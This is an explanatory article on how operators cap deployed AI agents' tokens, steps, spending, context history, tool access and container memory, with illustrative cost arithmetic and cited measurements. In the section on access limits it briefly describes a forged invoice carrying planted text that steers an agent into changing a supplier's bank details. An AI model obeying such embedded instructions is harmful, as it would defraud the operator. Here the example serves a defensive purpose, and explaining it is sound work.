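# How operators' limits on compute, memory and tool access constrain deployed AI agents

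## How an agent works and what an operator can limit

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the model ends the loop or something interrupts it. Companies deploy agents to write code, research markets and process paperwork, often without supervision. The person or organisation that deploys an agent is its operator. The operator decides how much computation the agent may use, how much of its own history it may draw on, and which tools and accounts it may access. These limits save money and contain damage, but they can also lower the quality of the work or leave an agent repeating itself, and the operator does not always find out.

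### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text. To open a file or query a database, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that sends the model text, carries out its requests and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, and the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. Providers measure and bill model use in tokens. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole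 prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message that contains no tool call.

A step is one model call and the tool calls it makes, and a run is everything from the request to the final stop. Manuals often use "turn" instead, but its meaning varies. Bolin uses it for everything from a user's message to the answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it for a single step in its guide to the agent loop. In the guide's example, an agent with failing tests to repair runs the tests in the first step, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth. By that definition, a cap of two turns would end the run before the edit.

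An agent that reconciles supplier invoices might read each invoice, look up the matching purchase order in a database, and email the supplier if the two disagree. If the job takes 60 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens to the history (the numbers are illustrative), the history ends at 300,000 tokens. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history every time. If each of n steps adds d tokens, call k carries the output of the k − 1 steps before it, and the model receives d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens of history over the run. For this agent that is 8.85 million tokens, almost thirty times the new material, and doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple it. Bolin describes the same quadratic growth in Codex and its remedy, caching. The provider reuses the computation it has already done on the unchanged beginning of the prompt, so the work of running the model grows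 roughly in line with the new text.

Every model has a context window, which is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of 1 million tokens for its newer models and 200,000 for the rest. Instructions, tool definitions, tool results and the answer in progress all count toward this limit. Caching saves money but doesn't free any space in the window. The invoice agent would fill the smaller window at around step 40, with a third of the job still to do, but it would finish the job without filling the larger one.

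### Compute, memory and access

Compute limits cover tokens, steps, money, time and reasoning effort. According to *Budget*, a manual page for the software company Docker's agent tool, an operator can cap a run's spending, tokens or working time, in any combination, and a run with no declared budget has no ceiling. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate stop codes for limits on turns, total tokens and output tokens. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons within each step. Lowering it makes a run cheaper but doesn't fix a point at which the run must end.

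An operator can easily choose carelessly among these limits. Anthropic lists invoice and receipt extraction among the example workloads for its agent software, and its sample code caps a run at 20 turns. That is plenty for reading one receipt, but the invoice agent would get only a third of the way through its task before reaching the cap.

Memory limits restrict what the model can take into account. The model's maker fixes the size of the context window, but the operator decides how much of it to fill and what the harness does when the history nears that limit. A common method is compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. The operator can also let the agent store notes outside the window and read them back. *MarkovSim* (2026), a paper about a harness for long computer simulations, points out that relying on such notes alone is a weakness, because stored notes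 help only if the agent retrieves the right one at the right time.

Access limits cover tools, files, network connections and accounts. An operator can remove a tool, allow it only for certain commands, or require a person's approval for each use. These controls vary in what they cover, and an operator can easily assume they cover more than they do. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex, a restricted area where commands run, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

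The most obvious reason to limit compute is cost. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's hosted agents, explains that an unsupervised agent has no natural stopping point on spending, so a research task can drift into another hundred page fetches and a coding agent can retry an unreliable test until morning. Capacity is another reason, because many customers share a provider's machines. Anthropic's list of errors for the coding agent Claude Code distinguishes rate limits on a customer's requests from an overload error, which means the service is at capacity across all users. The provider imposes those limits on the operator, but an operator with many agents on one account has the same problem on a smaller scale, since one runaway agent can exhaust an allowance that the others need.

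Operators limit an agent's memory because the context window is finite and resending a long history costs money. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens in the context grows, so an operator may want a shorter history than the window allows.

Operators limit an agent's access to tools mainly to contain mistakes and attacks. An agent that can email suppliers can email the wrong ones. A forged invoice can contain text written to steer the agent, such as an instruction to change a supplier's bank details. If the agent has no tool that writes to the payments system, neither a mistake nor a forged invoice can cause it to change records there.

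The three kinds of limit affect one another. Tool definitions occupy space in the context window before the agent has done any work, so removing unused tools frees memory. Large tool outputs take up memory and cost money. A tight memory limit can raise the compute bill if the agent loses purchase orders it has already looked up and has to retrieve them again.

### Hard caps and advisory budgets

A hard cap is a limit that software outside the model enforces, whatever the model does. An advisory budget is a limit that the model is told to stay within but that nothing enforces.

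Anthropic offers both advisory and enforced limits. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown of tokens that the model uses to pace its work and finish in an orderly way. The company calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap" because the model may occasionally exceed it when stopping an action halfway would do more harm than finishing it. The countdown covers everything the agent does on one user request. A separate, enforced setting covers only a single response, which it truncates at the limit. A limit of 20,000 tokens per response would still allow the invoice agent to generate 1.2 million tokens over 60 steps. To limit the whole run, an operator needs a cap on steps, total tokens or money.

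An agent can exceed even a hard spending cap. Avilla set a cap of $0.10 on an agent that was writing a market brief, and the platform stopped it at $0.12 because it checks spending between model calls and lets the call that crosses the cap finish. Anthropic's guide to the agent loop describes the same margin for its own spending cap, plus whatever any subagents (further agents that the first one starts for parts of the task) spend before they stop. Avilla's overrun was as high as 20 per cent because the cap was so small. A single agent can exceed its cap by at most the price of one call, though a late call in a long run costs more than an early one because it includes the whole history.

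### What the agent sees at a limit

An agent can respond to a limit only if text about it reaches the model. Often the notice goes to the harness or the operator instead.

An answer that reaches its token ceiling breaks off, even in the middle of a sentence or a tool call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the response then carries a code giving the reason it ended, which the harness has to check. If the break fell inside a tool call, the harness must repeat the request with a higher ceiling to get the whole call. A harness that skips the check could treat half a report on the invoices as the finished one. The model can detect the break only if a later call includes the unfinished answer in its history.

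When an agent reaches a cap on steps or spending, the harness stops calling the model, so the agent isn't told that it has been stopped. Anthropic's harness gives the operator an error code and no final answer. In Avilla's demonstration, the agent had made eleven tool calls and written nothing when the cap took effect. The platform had kept the files and the conversation, so when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83. If a command that the agent started needs more memory than the machine allows, the operating system may kill that command, but the agent continues. It then works from whatever the harness reports about the failure, which may be only an error number.

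A refusal gives the agent more information. When an operator has blocked a tool, Anthropic's harness returns a rejection message in place of the tool's result. Anthropic writes that Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, though this is the vendor's description of usual behaviour, not a measured rate. Because the message stays in the history, the invoice agent can write in its report that it had no access to the purchase-order database.

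An agent can also lose history without any notice. Anthropic's system used to cut overlong requests silently, but models from Claude Sonnet 3.7 onward return an error instead, according to the October 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. Some harnesses and chat programs still cut text silently. *SmoothAgent* (2026), a paper on running agents efficiently, describes the simplest rule, in which the harness removes the oldest turns once the number of turns exceeds a limit. The paper's justification is that recent exchanges usually matter most for the next step. That is usually true, but the oldest text may contain the assignment. Compaction carries a milder form of the same risk. Anthropic warns that a summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises operators to put lasting rules in a file that the harness sends with every request.

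Suppose the first message to the invoice agent included a rule against emailing any supplier with an open legal dispute. At step 41 the harness drops that message to make room. Nothing in the remaining text indicates that a rule is missing, so the agent emails a supplier with an open dispute. The agent may also repeat its own actions, such as sending an email a second time after the record of the first has been dropped.

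Compaction at least leaves a summary, but the summary does not show what was left out. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that the summarising model may misjudge what the agent will later need, and that the resulting errors cannot be detected from the shortened context alone. The paper promotes a rival method, which is a motive for stressing this problem, but the argument holds regardless of that method's merits. An agent can check a doubtful statement against its sources, but it is much less able to check for one that is missing.

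*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, collects cases in which agents with missing history treated a dead player as alive in the party game Werewolf, or put forward the same question in every round. The survey also warns that agents may forget their original instructions, which leaves them open to attack. The studies behind these cases date from 2023 and 2024, when context windows were mostly smaller, so they are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail now.

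A harness can warn an agent before material is lost. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes a harness that shows the agent the same token estimates it uses to enforce its limit, and keeps archived material recoverable unless the agent deletes it. An agent that sees those estimates has at least a chance to save the dispute rule before it is removed.

### Stuck runs and degraded runs

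A limit can leave a run stuck or degraded. A stuck run repeats itself or waits without getting nearer to its goal, as when the invoice agent keeps sending the same query to a database it isn't allowed to read. A degraded run continues or finishes, but the agent does worse work than it would without the limit. To save tokens, the invoice agent might compare only the totals on the last twenty invoices and then report that it had reconciled all the invoices.

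Stopping early is not by itself either of these. Avilla's agent stopped with its work intact, the platform recorded why, and the agent needed only more money to finish the job. But if nobody had been listening for the notice, the task would have waited indefinitely.

To find out when a limit only saves resources and when it leaves a run stuck or degraded, someone has to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the limit, and examine the work. A bill doesn't show the difference, and a log of completed runs shows only part of it, because a degraded run is one that is worse than what the agent would have done without the limit. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a study of coding agents that lose parts of their history, notes that papers proposing ways to manage context evaluate them by tasks solved and tokens processed. Those two figures would reveal an invoice agent that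 never finishes, but they could easily miss one that finishes after emailing the same supplier twice.

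## Setting limits on tokens, steps and spending

To set a sensible cap on an agent's spending, an operator first runs the agent on typical tasks with only a very high emergency ceiling and records what each run uses. The operator then plots the distribution, chooses a cap from it, and decides whether the cap applies to a call, a run, an agent, a team or a month, and what happens when the agent reaches it. An operator who copies a number from a manual skips the measuring and plotting. The 20 turns in Anthropic's sample code and the 100,000 tokens in Docker's sample configuration would both be far too few for the invoice agent, which takes 60 steps and would pass 100,000 tokens on the sixth.

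### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

The invoice agent would run out so early because each step resends the history. In this illustrative example, the resent history comes to 8.85 million tokens over 60 steps, and the 300,000 new tokens bring the total to 9.15 million. The first ten steps account for 3 per cent of that total and the last ten for 30 per cent. In general, if each of *n* steps adds *a* new tokens, the agent processes *a*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total.

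A cap on steps is a poor way to control cost, because two agents can stop at the same step when one has processed twice as many tokens by reading longer documents. Token use also grows faster than the number of invoices, so a token cap that rises only in proportion to that number will cut off large batches. Splitting the work reduces token use. Two runs of 30 steps process 4.65 million tokens in total, about half as many as one run of 60 steps.

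Prompt caching reduces the bill, but the bill still grows in the same way as a run gets longer. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, separates the four kinds of token that providers report: uncached input, text newly written to the cache, text read back from the cache, and output. In a long run, most of the history sent again with each call is read back from the cache, which providers usually sell at a discount. Each call needs little new computation. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of agents that build circuit simulations, a median of 2,900 tokens per request were newly computed.

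Suppose, for illustration, that cached text costs a tenth as much as new text. The invoice run then costs as much as 1.19 million full-price tokens instead of 9.15 million. But the provider still charges the discounted rate for the whole history at every call, so part of the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps multiplies the bill by about 3.5 instead of 4, and in any run longer than 21 steps the resent history costs more than all the new material. This is consistent with measurements of coding agents in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where input tokens dominated the cost even with caching.

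Caching also makes a token cap work differently from a money cap. A token cap that counts cached and new text alike would count 9.15 million tokens for the invoice agent, whatever the discount on cached text. Tokens are also a poor unit for comparing models. A consultant interviewed for IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* pointed out that a cheaper model may use many more tokens if it has to repeat a task until it gets it right. A money cap avoids both problems, but only if the harness has the prices. If a model has no price data, such as one on a private server, Docker's tool displays a warning but counts nothing toward the money cap. A money cap is usually the best main limit, with a generous cap on steps or tokens as a backup in case a price is missing.

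### Measuring runs without a cap

An agent given the same task twice will not use the same number of tokens. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times and found that the most expensive repeat typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34, which means that roughly two thirds of repeats fall between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost multiplied by 1.34. Rewording the task description did not narrow the spread.

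These three results are more consistent than they seem. If costs follow a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a spread of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times as much. Under the same assumption, the 95th percentile for repeats of one task is 1.6 times the median, and the 99th is twice the median. But the curve doesn't fit the worst runs, since it makes a thirtyfold difference practically impossible. Operators need data from actual runs to judge how expensive the worst ones can get.

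Estimating token use is a poor substitute for measuring it. Bai and colleagues used software faults that experts had rated for difficulty, but the ratings were only weakly related to token use. About 7 per cent of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts were no better. Their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model's forecasts were too low. *TokenCast* (2026), which tests forecasting during the run, found a wide spread across repeated runs on all four of its benchmarks. Its forecasts beat the agent's own partly because they gave wider ranges.

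The operator therefore has to collect enough runs to include the expensive ones. With 59 runs, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one lies above the true 95th percentile. The same chance for the 99th percentile requires 299 runs. An operator with 40 logged runs can't tell where the 99th percentile is and should set a loose cap until there are more. Plotting different kinds of task separately also helps. In Bai's set, the problem that used the most tokens used about 7 million more on average than the one that used the least, so a single cap for all of them would be loose for the small jobs and tight for the large ones.

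### How success depends on the budget

The distribution of use shows how many runs a cap would stop, but the operator also needs to know how many of those runs would have succeeded. Some of the best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what models can do in cyberattacks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate but cost twice as much as the doubling before, so each further point cost more than the last. The agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

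AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, covers more kinds of work. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. The tokens an agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

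These curves probably overstate the benefit of large budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind the later post, that the software in the cyber tests told the agent whether it had solved the task. Such an agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and it never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The invoice agent gets no such feedback on its reconciliation. The researchers also ran five other benchmarks with and without this feedback, and it made the most difference on a set of expert questions and a set of programming tasks.

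Other measurements show much smaller gains. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On an easier set, nearly all the successes came within 2.5 million tokens. Differences between older and newer models may explain much of the disagreement. AISI reports that many models reached a plateau quickly until late 2025, and that newer ones make better use of large budgets. The type of task also matters. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, but the highest-scoring model in investigations of security records spent less than some of its rivals.

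Bai and colleagues' results seem to contradict AISI's more directly, but the two studies measured different things. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The most expensive runs contained many repeated views and edits of the same file. This ranking compares runs that happened to be cheap with runs that happened to be expensive, and a run often becomes expensive because the agent has gone wrong. AISI measured how many more tasks agents solve when they may continue for longer. Both results can be true if most of the expensive runs have gone wrong but some of them still recover.

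A cap can also be so low that the agent wastes nearly all the tokens it uses. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, one model with a budget of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 construction runs, because the agent used up the budget before it had written anything. About three quarters of the output from the study's locally run models was reasoning. The researchers then doubled the enforced budget on two of the tasks but left the old figure in the instructions. The agent passed 4 of 4 runs, up from 1 of 8, though these samples are small.

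### Choosing between the 95th and 99th percentile

An operator can work out the effect of a cap from finished runs without running the agent again. *Beyond Success Rate* does this by counting a run as a success under a lower cap only if the agent had succeeded before reaching that cap. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the cap, which is reasonable if nobody tells it about the limit but doubtful if it sees a countdown.

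Suppose the operator of the invoice agent has logged 1,000 runs, of which 900 succeeded (all figures are illustrative). The 95th percentile of token use per run is 20 million, and the 99th is 40 million. The 950 runs below the 95th percentile used 9 million tokens on average, the next 40 used 26 million, and the top ten used 80 million. The operator's log shows that 24 of the 40 runs between the two percentiles succeeded, as did one of the top ten.

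| | Cap at the 95th percentile | Cap at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per run | 20 million tokens | 40 million tokens |
| Runs stopped | 50 | 10 |
| Tokens saved | 840 million (8%) | 400 million (4%) |
| Successful runs lost | 25 | 1 |
| Tokens used by runs that are stopped | 1,000 million | 400 million |

The lower cap saves 440 million more tokens but loses 24 more successes, so it saves about 18 million tokens per lost batch. At an average price of $0.40 per million tokens, most of them cached, that is about $7. Having a clerk reconcile the batch by hand costs more, so the 99th percentile is the better cap. In general, a lower cap is worthwhile only if the money it saves per additional lost success exceeds the value of one success.

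The answer depends mostly on how often the expensive runs succeed. If only 4 of the 40 had succeeded, the saving would be $44 per lost batch, and the choice would be much closer. A tight cap makes more sense for a model that keeps working on hopeless tasks. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on problems that all eight of their models failed than on problems that all eight solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more.

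Irregular proposed a different measure, the cost per success, which AISI describes as a way to choose a budget for tests. For each possible cap, the operator divides the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. The result is high at very low caps because few attempts succeed. It falls as the cap rises, then increases again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already failed. For the invoice agent it is 10.9 million tokens at the 95th percentile and 11.1 million at the 99th, so the lower cap is slightly better by this measure. This is because the measure counts only the tokens used per success, not what a success is worth. It suits an operator who can replace a failed task with another, but someone still has to finish every batch the invoice agent leaves unreconciled.

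An operator can also use both percentiles, alerting a person at the 95th and stopping the run at the 99th. The 40 runs in between then take some of that person's attention but aren't cut off.

### Deciding what the cap covers

A cap on a single call limits the length of one answer and how far a run can overshoot its budget. A cap on the whole run stops an agent that has gone wrong. A monthly cap for an agent or a team keeps total spending within budget, but if one runaway run uses it up, the healthy runs under that cap stop too. Most operators need at least a run cap and a monthly cap, and those who use subagents must also decide how to divide the run's budget among them.

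An easy mistake is to give each subagent its own copy of the cap. If the invoice agent starts ten subagents, one for each supplier, and each has a limit of $1, the run can spend $10. Docker avoids this with named budgets. Agents that list the same name share one budget, and a budget for the whole run applies on top. An agent can belong to several budgets, and the run stops when any of them runs out. If an operator misspells a budget's name, the tool reports an error at the start instead of leaving the agent without a cap.

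When subagents share a budget, one that gets stuck in a loop can use up what the others need. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose dividing the budget in advance. Their contract is a formal description of a task in seven parts: the inputs, the required outputs, the permitted skills, the resource limits, the time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for ending. An agent that delegates work writes a smaller contract for each subagent, under a rule they call conservation. For each resource, such as tokens or money, all the agents' combined use must not exceed the budget in the contract above them.

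Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent of the budget as a reserve. The coordinating agent can split the rest equally, in proportion to each subtask's expected difficulty, or by negotiation. With a $10 budget, a 15 per cent reserve and five subagents, an equal split gives each subagent $1.70. If one finishes after spending $1, the remaining 70 cents return to a common pool for the others. A subagent stuck in a loop can spend only its own share and whatever the coordinator adds from the pool.

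The paper opens with an eleven-day loop that cost $47,000 and reports four experiments testing the scheme with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second reviewed it. With a contract, the pair used 90 per cent fewer tokens, an average of 3,461 against 34,606, while the success rate fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, a difference of five problems. The paper reports that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a sample of 70 is too small to rule out a real loss.

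It is also unclear which part of the contract saved the tokens. Agents under contract had a budget of 50,000 tokens, but they also had a limit of three revision rounds, compared with six for the others, and saw running updates on their usage. Even without a contract, the average run used well under 50,000 tokens, so the token cap can have affected only unusually long runs. The limit on rounds and the updates probably account for much of the saving.

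A second experiment tested the division of budgets among three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violation of the conservation rule, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the software halted it. The software adds up the agents' shares in advance, so it can guarantee that they don't exceed the total. But it gets a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can't guarantee that actual consumption will stay within the total.

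A third experiment compared settings for speed and for quality on 50 logic puzzles. Agents with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 70 per cent, and agents with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit solved 86 per cent. The faster setting ran out of time on 26 per cent of the puzzles, and the slower one on 10 per cent. Both differences are 16 percentage points, so the time limit alone may explain the result. An operator who tightens two limits at once will also have trouble telling which one lowered performance.

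### Late checks and overspending

The less often the software checks an agent's usage, the further the agent can exceed its cap. Docker's tool checks after each step, so a single agent can overshoot by one step. The invoice agent's sixtieth call processes 300,000 tokens, so the operator should set the cap at least 300,000 tokens below the most the agent may use. If several subagents work at the same time, each may have a call in progress when they reach the cap, and the margin has to cover all of those calls.

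Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* describes a monthly limit for agents on the company's data platform. The operator labels an agent, sets a number of credits and chooses what happens at each threshold, such as a warning at 80 per cent and the removal of access at 100 per cent. Snowflake calculates usage only periodically, so it can take up to eight hours to enforce the limit after an agent passes it, or up to two hours with a faster option.

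The possible overspend is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. An agent that uses 10,000 credits evenly over a 30-day month spends about 14 an hour, so a delay of eight hours adds just over 1 per cent. If the agent gets into a loop and spends, for example, 50 times as fast, the same delay adds over 5,500 credits, more than half the monthly budget. Periodic checks work well for slow growth in use but poorly for a runaway agent, so each run also needs its own cap.

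A budget can also miss spending altogether. When a request starts in Snowflake's CoWork product and calls an agent, Snowflake attributes the cost to CoWork, so a budget that covers only the agent doesn't include it. A prepaid balance doesn't cap spending if it refills automatically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that the head of the software company Maxio spent $1,000 on a coding agent in one weekend. He had set his account to add another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out.

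### What happens when the agent reaches the cap

The simplest response when an agent reaches a limit is to stop the run and tell someone why. Docker's tool reports which setting ended the run and records the stop separately from a normal finish. If the run reaches its step limit, the tool offers to continue. A budget stop is final, and the operator has to edit the configuration to raise the limit. The offer to continue is convenient when someone is watching, but nobody will answer it during an unattended overnight run.

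The operator can also act before the money runs out. Snowflake can trigger an action on projected as well as actual spending. It also lets an operator restore access for selected users after the limit is reached, and set a final stop at 200 per cent of that limit. Operators can instead switch the agent to a cheaper model, which may keep it running but produce worse work that nobody notices. Any of these responses should leave enough money for the agent to save its state and list what is unfinished. Ye and Tan's reserve of 10 to 15 per cent is a reasonable starting point, but their experiments did not compare different reserves.

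### Company spending caps in 2026

In 2026 many large companies capped what their employees could spend on AI tools, often after using up a year's budget in months. Uber spent its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that the company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent, so someone using two can spend up to $36,000 a year. The programmer and writer Willison (2026) was not surprised by the overrun, since Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

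Apple's limits are higher but falling. Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* reports that the company cut the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 and planned to go as low as $100 for some teams. Many groups outside engineering had a cap of $100 a day, and Apple considered $25 for some of them. Employees can ask senior managers for an exemption. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Apple declined to comment. Gurman also reports a $200 weekly limit at Tesla. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* cites SemiAnalysis research that found monthly caps from $250 at some companies to about $2,000 at Workday and Stripe.

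Some reported spending limits are not hard caps. Accenture pays $29 a month per employee for Claude from central funds and charges anything beyond that to the employee's project. Business Today's *AI is changing how you work* reports that the company clarified that the $29 is not a hard limit. Microsoft told staff to spend more carefully but set no formal cap, according to ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*.

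The main argument for caps is that companies can't connect AI spending to results. Uber's chief operating officer told Fortune (2026) that without a direct line to useful features for customers, "that trade becomes harder to justify". In Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, managers at advertising agencies also argue that a limit makes people ask whether a task needs AI at all. One agency found that its cap stopped some staff from using AI for repetitive work that ordinary software could do better.

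Digiday reports concern that caps discourage experiments while AI companies' heavy investment keeps prices low. A consultant quoted in Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI* called rising token costs "a feature, not a bug", but conceded that there was waste. Employees may also respond to caps by moving their spending instead of reducing it. SemiAnalysis found that some workers wrote first drafts in Microsoft's Copilot because it didn't count against their token budgets.

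None of these reports measures how a cap affected the work, so they can't settle the argument, but they do suggest that most caps affect few people. Some Apple employees said that few colleagues had used their full $300. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* gives a median of $300 a month at Microsoft, based on a small share of the workforce, while some workers spent between $10,000 and $28,000. As with agent runs, the savings and the possible losses both come from the few most expensive cases, and the amount spent doesn't show whether a heavy user is wasteful or unusually productive. The advertising agency Brainlabs has department heads review the work of anyone who reaches a spending tier, and raises the allowance if the work is good.

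A cap on each employee's usage does not limit how much of it a single agent can use. An employee who runs short can ask for more or save the rest for urgent work, but an agent left running overnight can use a whole day's allowance on one bad task, which also stops the employee's other agents. An agent that runs on a company account, as the invoice agent might, may not fall under any employee's cap. The finance company Ramp has a rule aimed at agents themselves. Its economist told IT Brew that staff may not use the most advanced models for certain tasks that repeat in a loop overnight, such as preparing a daily news briefing.

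## Setting limits on the machine the agent works on

An agent that runs programs needs a computer as well as a model. Its programs use processor time, working memory (RAM) and elapsed time, and a token cap limits none of these directly. RAM holds the data of running programs and is unrelated to the context window. Suppose the invoice agent runs a script that compares scanned invoices with a spreadsheet of purchase orders. The model needs only a few hundred tokens to start the script, but the script may need several gigabytes of RAM. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, found almost no correlation between the number of tokens a coding agent produced and its peak RAM use (r = −0.14). A command that hangs uses no tokens, so only a time limit can stop it.

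### Guaranteed allocation and kill threshold

Operators usually run an agent's programs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and its own share of the machine. Two settings control the container's RAM: the guaranteed allocation, which the system reserves for it, and the kill threshold, above which the operating system may kill programs inside it. *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, a manual page for Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, calls these the "request" and the "limit". A container can exceed its guaranteed allocation as long as the machine has RAM to spare.

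Processor time also has a guaranteed share and an upper limit, but a container that reaches the upper limit only slows down. A container that exceeds its memory limit can have a program killed. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the operating system does this only when it detects a memory shortage, so a container may stay above its limit for a while, and the same job might succeed one day and fail the next. If an operator sets only a limit, Kubernetes also uses it as the request, which is the guaranteed amount. A 6 GB limit then reserves 6 GB, even if the agent rarely needs 2 GB.

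How much an agent loses when a process is killed depends on where its harness runs. If the harness is outside the container, the agent loses one command and can try something else. Zheng and colleagues ran the harness in the same container as the tools, where a kill can destroy the history of the whole run. Their system gives each command a separate limit, and slows or freezes less important programs before killing anything. They tested it by replaying the recorded RAM use of three agents, which together needed about 1,233 MB, under a 1,100 MB limit. All three finished with the system, but one was killed without it. The test used no live agents, so it doesn't show how an agent would react to the slowdown.

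Operators should also check that a limit works as they expect. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage several jobs at once, each container had a recorded limit of 8 GB that nothing enforced, and some exceeded it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) describes a cap of about 5.7 GB on each process, which protects the machine from one runaway program but still lets an agent that starts several programs use far more in total.

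### How much RAM agents use

Zheng and colleagues measured Claude Code's memory use on 144 software tasks with no limits on its containers. The harness used a steady 185 MB, approximately. Tool calls often raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. Peaks ranged from 197 MB on the lightest task to about 4 GB on the heaviest, where the peak was 15.4 times the average.

Memory use depends much more on the command than on the length of the run. Git commands, which track changes to code, added 13.5 MB on average, while the heaviest 5 per cent of test runs added at least 518 MB with one of the two models. Repetition can also increase the total, so a limit that is adequate for the first attempt may be too low for a later one. In most tasks, the agent ran the same tests three or more times in a row at some point, and in the worst case 502 MB remained in use afterwards.

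A kill threshold near average memory use would therefore stop many healthy runs, but a guaranteed allocation at the peak would leave most of the RAM idle. Zheng and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of it would be wasted, since peak demand occurs less than 2 per cent of the time. Their study covers one harness and two fairly small models, so the pattern of short bursts is more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact amounts.

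### Accidental kills and heavier methods

The best evidence on how these limits affect an agent's success comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, its scores didn't match the official ones, and as many as 6 per cent of tasks failed because of container errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of processor capacity and RAM for each task. Anthropic's system used that amount as both the guaranteed allocation and the limit at which a run was killed, so a brief spike in usage could end a run. The system behind the official leaderboard enforced the limits less strictly.

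Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8 per cent of runs under strict enforcement to 2.1 per cent at three times the recommended amounts and 0.5 per cent without a cap. The drop from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

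Unlike the error rate, the success rate changed little between strict enforcement and three times the recommended amounts. The difference was just under 2 percentage points, which was within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amounts, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. Without a cap, the agent succeeded 6 points more often than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

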